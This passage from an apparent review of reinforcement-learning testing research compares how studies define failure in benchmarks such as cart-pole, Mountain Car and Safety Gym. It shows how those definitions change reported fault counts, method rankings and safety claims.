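| Betten and colleagues | Four MinAtar games | Game ends within ten steps | Game lasts longer | 10 | Failure |

### Four kinds of definition

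Nearly all of these rules belong to one of four kinds, or combine two of them:

- Physical harm: a run fails if the ending stands for damage or injury. Examples are STARLA's track exits, a crash in Lunar Lander and a collision in CARLA.
- Any early termination: a run fails if the environment stops it before the step limit, whatever the cause. This covers the either-limit definition in cart-pole, the "unhealthy" states and, with a very short limit, the MinAtar games.
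- Task not completed in time: a run fails if the agent hasn't reached its goal when the steps run out, as in most Mountain Car studies.
- Low return: a run fails if its total reward (its return) is below a threshold. Acrobot is the example in Delta. Kang and colleagues also describe AgentFuzz, a tool that labels episodes as failed on this basis, and STARLA's reward fault works in the same way.

The invalid action in Taxi doesn't fit any category well, because it breaks a rule of the task but doesn't necessarily hurt anyone, stop the run or make the taxi late.

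In the two small benchmarks, some of these kinds cover the same episodes. In cart-pole, an episode that terminates early also has a return below the maximum, unless it crosses a limit on the last step. Lin and colleagues observe that all successful cart-pole tests produce the same reward. Every timeout in Mountain Car has a return of −200. A tester could therefore replace the either-limit oracle in cart-pole, or the 200-step rule in Mountain Car, with a threshold on the return and get almost identical results.

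No threshold on the return could reproduce the track-only definition, because the reward is the same for both early endings. This is an advantage of STARLA's approach, whether or not its claim about damage is right. The either-limit oracle mostly turns the reward into a pass or a fail. That is a reasonable way to measure performance, but calling a failed episode a safety violation adds no information about safety.

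When a definition counts both harm and lateness as faults, as in the parking task, the total doesn't show how often the agent does damage. Testers can easily fix this by recording why each run stopped, since the simulator already has that information.

Comparing runs with each other still requires a definition of failure. Gross and colleagues compare cart-pole runs using metamorphic testing, which checks whether a change to the input affects the result as expected. They make an initial state easier by reducing the pole's lean, and they report a bug if the agent succeeds from the original state but fails from the easier one. The track-only definition would make this comparison misleading. From a steep lean, the pole might fall within a few steps, which counts as a pass. From a slight lean, the same agent might balance the pole long enough to drift off the track, which counts as a failure.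 The tester would then report a bug even though the agent kept the pole up for longer in the easier case. A smaller lean reliably makes the test easier only if dropping the pole counts as failure.

### The reasons that researchers give

Most of the researchers say little about why they chose their definitions. Only the STARLA study explains why one early ending of cart-pole should count as a fault and another shouldn't, and it bases the distinction on possible damage.

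He and colleagues do give a general reason, which is that they base safety violations on "standard environment termination criteria". This fits cart-pole, Hopper and Walker2D, but not Mountain Car, where the only termination is success, or Acrobot, where a total reward of −100 doesn't end the episode. Even where the reason fits, a termination signal doesn't make an ending unsafe.

Other researchers rely on precedent. Kang and colleagues say they follow the settings of earlier work, and for Mountain Car they cite the STARLA paper as one of two sources. Yet they count timeouts as failures, while STARLA counts them as passes, and they don't discuss the difference. A reader who followed the citation to look up "crash" would find a different definition from the one Kang and colleagues use. Xu and colleagues take their three benchmarks from the earlier testing literature, including Biagiola and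 Tonella. They re-ran many recorded tests, because an agent that failed a test early in its training might pass it later, but they kept the rule that separates passes from failures.

Lin and colleagues justify their classification by arguing that people design agents for particular tasks, and that those tasks come with oracles people have specified. This is a fair reason to count a fallen pole as a fault, since the task is to balance the pole, but it doesn't explain who specified the oracle or for what purpose. Mazouni and Gotlieb give no reason for their rules in cart-pole, Lunar Lander or Taxi, and Gross and colleagues give none for Lunar Lander.

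Betten and colleagues don't explain their ten-step rule either. They define an oracle as a function that takes the record of a run and returns pass or fail, and their method accepts any such function. They probably use a cut-off because these games continue until the player loses, so without one every run would eventually fail, as in the cart-pole trials of the 1980s. That doesn't explain why they chose ten steps.

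This omission is partly excusable. Most of these researchers want to know which testing method finds more failures, and applying one clear rule to every method may be enough for that. The either-limit definition is clear, and anyone with the benchmark can apply it without imagining a real machine. The missing reason matters more when researchers call the failures dangerous, as He and colleagues do, or when someone compares the numbers from two studies.

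Agreement between studies is also weaker evidence than it looks. Mazouni is an author of the MDPFuzz replication, the Gimitest paper and the work on reusable test suites, and the replication used Gimitest to run its cart-pole tests. The nearly identical Lunar Lander rules in the replication and the Gimitest paper probably reflect a single decision.

*Testing reinforcement learning systems* (Sunba, Hassine and Ahmed, 2026) reviews 49 studies published between 2013 and May 2025. It lists "fault identification complexity due to RL-specific failure definitions" and underdeveloped test oracles among the main challenges. This suggests that differences in how failure is defined extend well beyond cart-pole, but the abstract doesn't report how often two studies differ on the same benchmark.

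Lin and colleagues list 12 papers that tested agents on cart-pole, eight on Mountain Car and seven on Lunar Lander, and they appear to use counts from the same review. Three of the four cart-pole studies compared here use the either-limit definition, but the sample is too small to show that most testers do, and it isn't random. Finding out would require checking the oracle in each of the 12 papers.

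## How much do the reported results change with the definition?

On the same cart-pole runs, the either-limit definition gives at least as many failures as the track-only definition, because it counts falls of the pole as well as track exits. In Mountain Car, the STARLA study and its follow-up, SMARLA, count a run as a failure if the car crosses the left border, while the other studies discussed so far do so if the car runs out of time. No run can end in both ways, so the two definitions count entirely different runs, and either could give the higher total.

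### What the STARLA counts contain

Zolfagharian and colleagues compared their search with random testing at equal budgets in two scenarios. The search starts from 1,500 random episodes. The first scenario leaves these episodes out of the search's budget and their faults out of its total, and the second includes both. The table gives averages over repeated runs.

| Task | Starting episodes | Budget | Faults, STARLA | Faults, random testing | Gain |
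|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | Free | 5,441 | 2,367 (44%) | 1,789 (33%) | 32% |
| Cart-pole | Counted | 6,941 | 2,861 (41%) | 2,291 (33%) | 25% |
| Mountain Car | Free | 2,948 | 466 (16%) | 390 (13%) | 19% |
| Mountain Car | Counted | 4,448 | 657 (15%) | 591 (13%) | 11% |

All four gains are statistically significant, with p-values far below 0.01. The gains shrink in the second scenario because it adds a block of random testing to STARLA's result. In cart-pole, the 1,500 extra episodes brought 494 extra faults, a rate of 33 per cent, which is the usual rate for random testing.

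Every cart-pole fault in the table is a track exit. The published counts don't show how many of the other episodes ended with a fallen pole, so nobody can convert them to the either-limit definition. The average length of an episode does give a rough idea, though. The trained agent lasted 124 steps on average, and the limit was 200. Let p be the share of episodes that ended early. The others lasted 200 steps each, so they contributed 200 × (1 − p) steps to the average, and this contribution can't be larger than the average itself:

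200 × (1 − p) ≤ 124, so p ≥ 0.38

At least 38 per cent of the agent's episodes therefore ended at one of the two limits. The true share is probably much higher, because it would be 38 per cent only if those episodes ended almost immediately. If they ended at step 90 on average, the share would be 69 per cent.

Subtracting the 33 per cent of track exits from the 38 per cent of early endings does not give even a rough estimate of how often the pole fell. The 38 per cent is only a minimum, and the two figures come from different samples. The 38 per cent is based on the trained agent's average of 124 steps, while the 33 per cent comes from the random-testing episodes, for which the researchers varied the initial state. An agent may well fail more often from some starting positions than from others.

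A slightly bolder guess is possible for the better-trained agent in the SMARLA experiments. Zolfagharian and colleagues found track exits in 215 of 2,200 randomly generated episodes, or about 10 per cent, and the agent lasted 193 steps on average, 7 short of the 200-step limit. Judging by the monitor's alarm times, a typical exit came near step 145 and so ended the episode 55 steps early. Exits in 10 per cent of episodes would therefore lower the average by about 5.4 steps. Falls in 1 to 3 per cent of episodes could explain the remaining 1.6 steps, if they typically happened between steps 50 and 150. This estimate also mixes samples, but if it is roughly right, the two definitions would give similar failure rates for this agent.

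### Two agents that swap places

To see how much the definitions can differ, suppose a tester runs two cart-pole agents for 1,000 episodes each, from the same initial states.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Cart leaves the track | 250 | 50 |
| Pole falls | 50 | 350 |
| Step limit reached | 700 | 600 |
| Failure rate, track-only | 25% | 5% |
| Failure rate, either-limit | 30% | 40% |

Agent A fails five times as often as agent B under the track-only definition, but agent B fails more often under the either-limit definition because its 300 additional falls outnumber agent A's 200 additional exits. If agent B had only 150 falls, it would rank better under both definitions.

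Both rankings are correct, but they use different definitions of a fault. Agent B is the better choice for an operator whose cart runs beside a drop, and agent A for one who needs the pole to stay up. Someone who reads only "5 per cent failures" or "40 per cent failures" in a summary can't tell which definition the tester used.

### How a fall hides a track exit

Agent B's low rate of track exits may be partly due to its falls, since a fall ends the run before a cart that is drifting towards the edge can get there. Statisticians call this competing risks. In a medical study, for example, a patient who dies of a stroke can no longer die of cancer, so a rise in fatal strokes can lower the number of cancer deaths without making anyone less prone to cancer.

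The records do limit what the track-exit rates could have been if the simulator had kept running after each fall. Agent B's rate would have stayed at 5 per cent if none of its 350 falls had turned into a track exit, and risen to 40 per cent (400 exits) if all of them had. The same calculation gives agent A a rate between 25 and 30 per cent. This range lies inside agent B's, so the data don't show which agent is more likely to leave the track.

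The track-only failure rate can therefore also rise when an agent gets better at balancing. Suppose further training prevents 175 of agent B's falls. In 100 of those episodes the agent now balances until the step limit, and in the other 75 the cart eventually drifts off the track. Exits rise from 50 to 125, so the track-only failure rate rises from 5 to 12.5 per cent, even though the either-limit rate drops from 40 to 30 per cent.

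A similar case arose in an experiment in *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* (2017), which counts a cart-pole manoeuvre as unsafe if the pole leans more than 20 degrees while the cart is more than 0.3 units from the centre. One learned policy met this requirement but was useless for balancing, because it let the pole fall and so never risked moving the cart out of the central range. The paper's proposed method produced policies that met the safety requirement, but performance dropped significantly when the permitted probability of unsafe behaviour was as low as 5 per cent.

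*Safety through Permissibility* (2024) tests shields, which are filters that block an agent's unsafe actions. Its safety definition for cart-pole, by contrast, covers only the pole, but the environment also counts failures based on the cart's position. One of the compared methods performed poorly because of this mismatch, and another allowed actions that were safe by the definition but led to failure. A definition that covers either limit alone can therefore miss failures at the other.

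Testers can correct for part of the problem by dividing exits by steps rather than by episodes. The STARLA agent's 33 exits per 100 episodes, at 124 steps each, come to about 2.7 exits per 1,000 steps. The SMARLA agent's 10 exits per 100 episodes, at 193 steps each, come to about 0.5. The relative gap between the agents is larger per step than per episode, since the SMARLA agent had more time to leave the track and still did so less often. These figures are approximate because the averages again come from different samples. The correction is also incomplete, because the cart starts near the middle and the early steps of an episode carry hardly any risk of an exit.

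### Safety failures that are mostly slowness

In the evaluation of Delta, the tool that searches for both safety failures and inefficient behaviour, one label covers several kinds of definition. For each agent, He and colleagues reported the average number of "safety failures" per run across five separate two-hour runs. They also measured how often each agent succeeded in 100 ordinary episodes, and they repeated the safety tests after retraining the agents.

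| Environment | What counts as a failure | Failures per run | Success in ordinary episodes | Failures per run after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | Early termination | 77.4 | 97% | 0 |
| Mountain Car | Goal not reached in time | 167.2 | 99% | 37.4 |
| Acrobot | Low return | 1,183.6 | 93% | 265.0 |
| Hopper | Early termination | 154.4 | 97% | 106.2 |
| Walker2D | Early termination | 251.8 | 95% | 105.0 |

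The failures in the five tasks add up to 1,834.4 per run. Mountain Car and Acrobot, where the criterion is slowness or a low return, account for 1,350.8 of them, or about 74 per cent. He and colleagues don't add the failures up, but a reader who wanted to know how many safety failures the tool had found would naturally do so, and would mostly be counting episodes that were slow or had a low return.

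The number of Acrobot failures depends heavily on the cut-off. The agent's average return was −81.3, so the cut-off of −100 is less than 20 steps worse than its average. A cut-off of −120 would be equally defensible and would presumably give far fewer failures. If only episodes that used all 500 steps counted as failures, the number might be close to zero.

Retraining also looks more effective because of these two tasks. Failures fall by 72 per cent over all five tasks, from 1,834.4 to 513.6, but by 56 per cent in cart-pole, Hopper and Walker2D alone. The larger fall is expected because He and colleagues retrained the agents on episodes in which the challenger had earned a higher reward. Where the safety criterion is based on reward or speed, learning from such episodes reduces "safety failures" almost by definition.

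The counts also can't be read as failure rates, because He and colleagues limited each run to two hours and don't report how many tests it included. They found more than twice as many failures in Mountain Car as in cart-pole, although the Mountain Car agent failed in only 1 of 100 ordinary episodes and the cart-pole agent in 3. With 100 episodes, the difference between 1 and 3 could be chance. Episodes last about 130 steps on average in Mountain Car and about 496 in cart-pole. If both simulators need the same time per step, almost four times as many Mountain Car tests fit into a run, which would more than explain the larger count.

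Mazouni, Gotlieb and colleagues criticise time budgets for a related reason. With a time budget, the number of faults depends on the computer and on how much calculation the testing method does between tests. When the researchers reran the original twelve-hour experiments with the fuzzer MDPFuzz, a simplified version without its most computationally intensive component ran the same number of tests in under six hours in nearly every task.

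### Comparing test methods

Most of these studies compare testing methods, and the definition of a fault affects the comparison even when every method uses the same one. First, it limits how far a method can outperform random testing. Random testing finds a fault in 33 per cent of the STARLA cart-pole episodes, so a perfect method could find only three times as many. For the invented agent B, a perfect method would find 20 times as many faults as random testing under the track-only definition and 2.5 times as many under the either-limit definition.

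The definition can also determine which testing method finds more faults. Suppose a search aimed at track exits produces 150 exits and 200 falls in 1,000 episodes with agent B, where random testing of initial states produced 50 exits and 350 falls. The search finds three times as many faults as random testing under the track-only definition, but fewer under the either-limit definition, 350 against 400. STARLA learns from labelled episodes to steer its search towards exits rather than falls, so its 32 per cent advantage in cart-pole would probably be larger or smaller under the other definition.

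Fuzzers use the oracle while they run, so the definition of a fault can affect which tests they create. As Mazouni, Gotlieb and colleagues describe MDPFuzz, it creates new tests from a pool of initial states and records those that fail. If a new test passes but earns less reward than the state it came from, MDPFuzz adds it to the pool and may alter it again later. Under the either-limit definition, an early fall is recorded as a failure. Under the track-only definition, the same fall is a pass with a low reward, so the fuzzer would add it to the pool and could spend much of its budget on further falls that don't count as failures.

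#### Labels for fault predictors

STARLA's fault predictor was trained on 2,111 cart-pole episodes, of which 733 were faulty, and 2,260 Mountain Car episodes, of which 456 were faulty. Always predicting "no fault" would therefore be right for 65 per cent of the cart-pole episodes and 80 per cent of the Mountain Car episodes. In cart-pole, the predictor reached 97 per cent accuracy with a suitable grouping of states, but only 63 per cent with the finest grouping, which is no better than always predicting "no fault".

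The either-limit definition would move every fall from the "no fault" group to the "fault" group. If 400 of the 1,378 non-faulty cart-pole episodes were falls, the faulty share would rise from 35 to 54 per cent, and always answering "no fault" would be right only 46 per cent of the time. Prediction would also probably be easier, because the predictor would only have to recognise episodes that stopped early instead of separating exits from falls.

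Xu and colleagues show how strongly such scores depend on the failure rate, although in their case the agent changed and the oracle stayed the same. When they reran 4,547 recorded parking tests with the final agent, 71 failures became passes and 20 passes became failures, and the failure rate fell from 2.6 to 1.4 per cent. They score predictors by the area under the precision–recall curve, a measure on which a random guesser's score equals the failure rate. With the new labels, their predictor's score fell from 0.156 to 0.120 but rose from 6 times to almost 9 times that of a random guesser. A narrower definition of failure would also lower the failure rate, so predictors' scores are hard to compare if their makers labelled episodes differently.

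#### Tests until the first failure

If an agent rarely fails, testers may care less about how many failures they find than about how soon they find the first one. Lin and colleagues measured how soon that happened with their own method, Prior Random Testing, and with several others. They first ran 100,000 random tests on each agent and found 226 failures in cart-pole, 164 in Lunar Lander, 56 in Mountain Car and 112 for the humanoid robot.

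If each random test fails with probability q, a tester needs 1/q tests on average to see the first failure. For cart-pole, this is 100,000 / 226, or about 442. The table's bottom row gives this expected number for each task, and the other rows give the averages Lin and colleagues measured over 20 repetitions.

| Tests until the first failure | Cart-pole | Lunar Lander | Mountain Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
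| Prior Random Testing | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
| Random testing, measured | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |
| Random testing, expected | 442 | 610 | 1,786 | 893 |

The measured values for random testing are close enough to the expected ones, given only 20 repetitions. Changing the definition would change the number of tests needed in inverse proportion to the number of failures. If half of the 226 cart-pole failures were falls, the track-only definition would leave 113, and random testing would need about 885 tests instead of 442.

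For the other methods, the effect is harder to predict. Prior Random Testing begins with the starts that its designers consider most difficult, such as a cart near one side that is already moving with its pole leaning. Those starts are difficult when the agent has to keep the pole up and the cart on the track. Under the track-only definition, some of them might be among the safest, because the pole would fall before the cart could leave the track. This agent's failures, though, cluster among starts on the left side of the track, so many of them may have been exits from the track, but Lin and colleagues don't report which limit the agent crossed.

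The definition also affected the choice of agents. Lin and colleagues wanted agents that rarely fail, so they repeated the training until random testing gave at least one failure but fewer than 500 in 100,000 tests. An agent with 40 exits and 600 falls in those tests would fail too often under the either-limit definition they used, but would qualify under the track-only definition.

MDPFuzz's result for Mountain Car, an average of 96 tests, also depends on whether the tests used to prepare the fuzzer are counted. The fuzzer needs a supply of passing tests before its search begins, and Lin and colleagues gave it 2,000, which an average of 96 can't include. Counting them would raise the total to about 2,096, hardly fewer than random testing needs. At a failure rate of 56 in 100,000, a tester who ran 2,000 random tests to prepare the fuzzer would find a failure during preparation about two times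 out of three. The oracle affects this preparation too, because it determines which tests pass.

The ranking of the methods would have changed again if Lin and colleagues had counted all failures. They point out that most of the other methods were designed to find many failures, often by concentrating on a region where they had already found one. One of these methods, which they call QD, needed 1,617 tests on average to find its first cart-pole failure, over three times as many as random testing. It then found many more by altering the failing tests, although it missed a whole region of failures.

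### Failing runs and distinct faults

A method that has found one failing initial state can usually find more by changing that state slightly. These all count as failures, but a developer may learn nothing new from them. The 250 track exits of the invented agent A could come from a single flaw, a slow drift to one side, while agent B's 50 exits could come from five different flaws.

Xu and colleagues address the simplest form of this problem, in which a search that starts from recorded failures finds the same ones again. They count a failure as novel only if its configuration differs from that of every recorded failure after rounding to four decimal places. Each method could submit 50 configurations for a real test. The best version of their method found 14.5 novel failures in the parking task, 21.5 for the humanoid and 12.2 in DonkeyCar, compared with 11.2, 17.6 and 6.8 for the best competitors.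 In DonkeyCar, the searches that started from known failures did worse because they used much of their budget repeating them.

Under this rule, a change in the third decimal place makes a failure novel even if the car then crashes in exactly the same way, but a change in the fifth does not. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) argue in *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* that testers should look for varied and informative failures, not simply for as many as possible. They compared random testing with MDPFuzz and with two search methods designed to produce varied behaviour, MAP-Elites and Novelty Search, giving each method 5,000 tests per run. They counted failing initial states and measured diversity by how many different kinds of behaviour led to a failure and how far apart the final states of the failing runs were.

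The methods ranked differently on these measures. In the Taxi task, MDPFuzz found 27 per cent fewer failing initial states than random testing, the worst result of all, but its failures ended in the most varied final states, up to 50 per cent farther apart than those from random testing. In Lunar Lander, MAP-Elites found up to 206 per cent more failing initial states than random testing and 189 per cent more kinds of faulty behaviour, but the final states of its failures tended to be more alike. Mazouni and colleagues suggest this is because the lander first touched the ground in many different places and then often hit the same edge of the landscape. Whether these count as many faults or one depends on whether the developer cares about the landing or the collision.

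He et al. report an even larger gap, but for "optimality bugs" rather than safety failures. An optimality bug is an initial state from which the challenger earns more reward than the tested agent. In Mountain Car, Delta found 3,752 such bugs per run. The researchers then divided the range of initial states into small cells and found that 58 cells contained at least one bug. When they grouped the agent's movements by similarity, only three or four patterns remained.

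Counting distinct faults can also change how the methods rank. In Hopper and Walker2D, the test generator GMT ranked second of four methods, behind Delta, by the number of optimality bugs found. It ranked last in both tasks when He and colleagues counted cells instead.

Counting distinct faults also requires defining when two faults are the same, and the count can be just as sensitive to that definition. In cart-pole, He and colleagues found about 106 optimality bugs. These formed 100 patterns of movement when runs had to be very similar to be grouped together, 25 with a looser threshold and 4 with the loosest. Xu and colleagues repeat their comparison for every number of groups from 2 to 40, which at least shows whether a method leads only for some of those numbers.

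The oracle decides which episode endings count as faults before those faults are grouped. Under the track-only definition, a cart-pole run can fail at the left or right edge of the track. The either-limit definition also counts the pole falling to the left or right. A tester who switched to it could therefore report a greater variety of faults in the same agent, but the added faults would be falls that the track-only definition deliberately excludes.

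### Scoring the same runs twice

The direct way to measure how the definition affects the results is to record one set of runs and score it under several oracles. None of the studies discussed here does this for cart-pole, and no such comparison seems to have been published for any control benchmark.

It would be easy to do. Betten and colleagues write the oracle as a function with two separate parts:

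O(x, π) = TC(exec(x, π))

Here x is a test case, made up of an initial state and a key that fixes all the random events, and π is the agent's policy. The complete record of the run is exec(x, π), and the criterion TC maps this record to 0 for a pass or 1 for a failure. A tester can keep the records and replace TC, which for cart-pole requires only the final position and angle from each run.

Re-scoring the recorded runs would be enough to measure the effect of the definition in random testing, where the oracle doesn't influence which tests the tester runs. With STARLA or a fuzzer, re-scoring would show how many recorded runs fail under each definition, but not what the search would have found using the other definition from the start. The tester would have to repeat the search to find that out.

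The records also end where the simulator stopped, so they can't show whether a cart would have left the track after the pole fell, or whether a car that crossed the left border in the custom Mountain Car would have reached the flag in the standard version. A tester could let the cart-pole simulation continue past the first limit and record when the agent crosses the other one. This would replace the wide range for agent B with a single number, but that number would be hard to interpret because the agent never learned what to do with a fallen pole.

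Work outside reinforcement learning shows that the choice of oracle can greatly change the results. *Stateful Testing for Deep Learning Compilers* (2026) compares five sets of checks on programs that translate neural networks into efficient code for a particular machine. Checking only for crashes detected 31 test cases that exposed real errors. Adding checks on the numerical results and other properties raised the number to 539, with only four false alarms. The comparison with cart-pole is limited because a compiler that produces wrong results is clearly defective, so the stricter oracle is better. In cart-pole, the dispute is about whether the additional failures are failures at all.

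The closest parallel is in tests of self-driving cars, where many researchers count it as a failure when a simulated car goes out of bounds, much as STARLA does when a cart leaves the track. *How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?* (2024) notes that it is still unclear whether this measure is a meaningful test of safety, and compares the simulated results with human observers' judgements. Re-scoring can show how much a result depends on the definition, but choosing between definitions requires outside evidence, such as these judgements.

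## Must a safety violation lower the reward or end the episode?

A safety violation can occur with a high or low reward, and with or without an early ending. The table gives an example of each combination, using the track-only definition for cart-pole. The simulator supplies each run's total reward and the reason it stopped, but a tester can establish whether the run broke a safety requirement only after stating that requirement.

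| Total reward | How the run stops | Safety violation? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Termination | Yes | A car drives fast for 29 steps and crashes on step 30 |
| High | Step limit | Yes | A robot reaches many goals by driving through danger zones |
| Low | Termination | Yes | The cart leaves the track at step 60 |
| Low | Step limit | Yes | A robot gets stuck in a danger zone and reaches no goal |
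| High | Termination | No | The mountain car reaches the flag quickly |
| High | Step limit | No | The pole stays up until time runs out |
| Low | Termination | No | The pole falls at step 20 |
| Low | Step limit | No | The mountain car never leaves the valley |

An oracle that marked every low-reward run as a failure would misjudge four of these eight examples, and an oracle that marked every termination as a failure would also misjudge four. The effect on a real test campaign depends on how common each combination is, and some benchmarks exclude several combinations by design.

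### Breaking a rule to earn more

In the STARLA study, Zolfagharian and colleagues point out that functional faults and reward faults often conflict, because an unsafe action can be the quickest way to the goal. For example, a driverless car arrives sooner if it skips stop signs. Suppose the car loses one point per second, and a trip takes 300 seconds, including five-second stops at four signs. The car scores −300 if it obeys the signs and −280 if it skips them.

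The researchers add that such a run can still have an acceptable reward even if the designer penalises unsafe actions. With a penalty of 3 points per skipped sign, skipping scores −292, which is still higher than obeying. A penalty of 6 lowers the score for skipping to −304, so obeying is better. But on a busier road where each stop takes ten seconds, obeying scores −320, so a penalty of 6 is too small.

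Ray, Achiam and Amodei argue in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that safety requirements should stay out of the reward, because a designer cannot check before training which penalty corresponds to the level of safety they want. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too severe, the agent may learn nothing.

Many testing tools search for failures by looking for starting positions that lead to low rewards, on the assumption that failures lie nearby. Lin and colleagues mapped the rewards of four well-trained agents across their starting positions and found that this assumption held much better in some tasks than in others. In cart-pole, all passing runs score the same, so rewards can't guide a search until it has already found a failure. In Lunar Lander, some starts in the middle of the range earned low rewards although the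 lander came down safely, which can draw a search away from the real failures. In Mountain Car, starts that lead to slow but successful runs surround the failing ones, so rewards get worse as the search gets closer to a failure.

QD, which was much slower than random testing in cart-pole, favours tests with low rewards, and its other results fit this pattern. In Mountain Car, it needed 656 tests on average to find the first failure, less than a third as many as random testing. In Lunar Lander, it did slightly worse than random testing.

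The success in Mountain Car is little evidence that the search can find safety violations, though. A failure there is a timeout, which always has the lowest possible reward, so searching for low rewards led to failures. If a violation earns extra reward, as skipping a stop sign does, the same search would move away from it.

### Runs that could have gone better

He and colleagues put inefficient behaviour in its own category, the optimality bug. Delta reports one when the challenger earns more reward than the tested agent from the same start. A tester can require a minimum margin, but the researchers set it to 0, so a one-point difference is enough.

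They use a challenger because nobody knows the best possible reward for most tasks, and training one on existing recordings is quicker than training new agents from scratch. The challenger can be worse overall. In Acrobot, its average reward was −84.2, slightly below the tested agent's −81.3, yet Delta found 5,450 starts per two-hour run from which the challenger did better. Each of these starts shows that a better run was possible, but many of the differences may be only a step or two.

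In a task with random events, the challenger could also win by luck. For those tasks, the researchers run both agents five times from each start and report a bug only if the challenger's rewards are significantly higher. They found 88 bugs per test run in a version of Hopper with random gusts of wind, compared with 1,739 in the ordinary version. Each comparison runs the agents five times as often, which could explain a drop to about 350. The rest of the drop probably comes from differences too small to distinguish from chance.

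The late Mountain Car runs and low-scoring Acrobot runs that Delta counts as safety violations seem to fit better as optimality bugs, though not perfectly. If the tested agent runs out of time in Mountain Car and the challenger reaches the flag at step 130, the rewards are −200 and −130, and Delta reports an optimality bug. If the challenger also runs out of time, both rewards are −200 and Delta reports no optimality bug, although the tested agent still failed to reach the flag. The judgment of whether an agent finished on time shouldn't depend on how well another agent did. It would be clearer to report late runs as task failures, and to also label them optimality bugs when the challenger did better.

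He and colleagues point out that a delivery robot that chooses congested routes is more likely to have an accident or run out of battery. That is a good safety reason to investigate slow runs, but the accident would be the violation, and a tester can record it when it happens. In Mountain Car, nothing bad can happen to a car that stays in the valley.

Flaws in the reward also affect the comparison with a challenger. Suppose the tested car obeys all four stop signs and scores −300, while the challenger skips them and scores −280. Delta would report a bug in the tested car, and retraining it on the challenger's better runs would teach it to skip stop signs. He et al. acknowledge that the oracle depends on the reward and suggest that testers add any missing concern to the reward, but testers would then again have to choose a penalty.

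### Violations that let the run continue

Ray and colleagues built Safety Gym, a collection of simulated robot tasks, to measure safety separately from performance. OpenAI's release note, *Safety Gym* (2019), presents it as a way to measure progress towards agents that respect safety constraints while they train. A robot has to reach a series of goals, press buttons or push a box. Its surroundings contain fragile vases, moving objects called gremlins, and hazards, which are circles on the ground that the robot can drive through. At every step, the environment returns a reward for the task and a separate cost, which by default is 1 if the robot did something unsafe in that step and 0 otherwise.

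In the experiments, every episode lasts 1,000 steps. A robot that spends 40 of them crossing hazards has a total cost of 40, and it keeps all the reward it earned by taking the shortcut.

Someone still has to decide what counts as unsafe. The easier and harder navigation tasks have the same physics, and the robot can touch a vase in either, but this counts as unsafe only in the harder one.

Ray and colleagues trained ordinary agents, whose rewards contained no information about costs, and agents that had to keep their average cost below a limit. The table gives averages over 18 tasks, with the results of PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, set to 1. "Lagrangian" marks a version that adjusts the penalty for costs during training until the agent meets the limit.

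| Algorithm | Reward | Cost above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 |

Ranking these agents by reward would put the two unsafe ones first. However, the safe ones were not always useful. With a four-legged robot, PPO-Lagrangian kept its costs close to the limit but earned almost no reward.

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is a later benchmark for the same field. *SafeDreamer* (2023) describes it as a library built on the Gymnasium interface and uses its navigation, button and pushing tasks. The library also includes walking and running robots. In *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the safety constraint for two of these robots is a limit on forward speed. Tasks of this type usually reward moving forward, so an agent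 can often earn more reward by exceeding the limit, and doing so need not make the robot fall.

Cart-pole has versions of this kind too. Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021), in *safe-control-gym*, provide simulations of a cart-pole and of small drones in which a user can write any requirement as

c(x, u) ≤ 0

where x is the state and u is the agent's action. If the cart must stay within 0.2 metres of the centre, for example, c is the cart's distance from the centre minus 0.2. A cart at 0.25 metres gives c = 0.05, which is a violation. The simulator checks each requirement at every step and reports the result separately from the reward. In their cart-pole experiments, the researchers then measured the fraction of time that each controller spent in violation.

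They also set the drone a task they call "impossible", in which the path it has to follow runs outside the area where it is allowed to fly, so tracking the path perfectly would require a violation. One controller, which combined a model of the drone with what it learned from data, stayed within the limits by following the path less closely. PPO with an added safety filter struggled to balance following the path with staying within the limits.

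Yuan and colleagues describe Google's Real-World RL suite as adding similar checks on the state to existing simulations, including a cart-pole. Its tasks include swing-up, in which the pole starts every run hanging down and the agent has to raise it, so a low pole can hardly be a safety violation there.

Papers that separate safety from reward and termination can still disagree about which cart-pole limit matters. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters* uses the cart-pole from safe-control-gym and requires the cart to stay within 0.2 metres of the centre. *Fuz-RL* (2026) uses the same simulator but requires the pole's angle to stay within 0.2, or about 11 degrees if the unit is radians. An agent can break either limit without breaking the other, since the pole can fall while the cart is in the middle, and the cart can roll half a metre to the side with the pole upright. The disagreement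 over track exits and fallen poles is an old one, but both papers state their constraint as a formula, so a reader can see the difference at once.

### A limit on average cost or a verdict on each run

The usual goal of training with costs is to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those that keep the expected cost low enough:

maximise E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T] subject to E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T] ≤ d

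Here r is the reward and c the cost at each step, T is the number of steps, and E means the average over many runs. People choose the limit d. Ray and colleagues set it to 25, which allows an agent to spend an average of 2.5 per cent of a 1,000-step episode in violation.

A policy can meet this limit and still break the safety requirement in every run. Suppose a tester runs two agents ten times each.

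| | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe steps per run | 20 in all ten runs | 0 in nine runs, 400 in one |
| Average cost | 20 | 40 |
| Meets the limit of 25? | Yes | No |
| Runs with a violation | 100% | 10% |

Under STARLA's definition, one faulty state makes an episode a functional fault, so agent C would fail every test. Under the average limit, agent C is acceptable and agent D isn't.

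The more useful measure depends on how the harm occurs. If the robot overheats a little more with every step it takes in a hot area, the total cost is a sensible measure and agent C is safer. If the first touch breaks a vase and later touches make no difference, the share of runs with a violation is more informative and agent D is safer. A count of unsafe steps is also the same for 20 one-step touches as for one touch that lasts 20 steps.

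The constrained approach can express a pass-or-fail requirement as well. Ray and colleagues mention chance constraints, which limit the probability that the total cost reaches some value C:

P(c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T ≥ C) ≤ d

With C = 1 and d = 0.05, at most 5 per cent of runs may contain a violation. A tester can apply both measures to the records of a finished campaign if those records include the cost of each step, not just the total over all runs.

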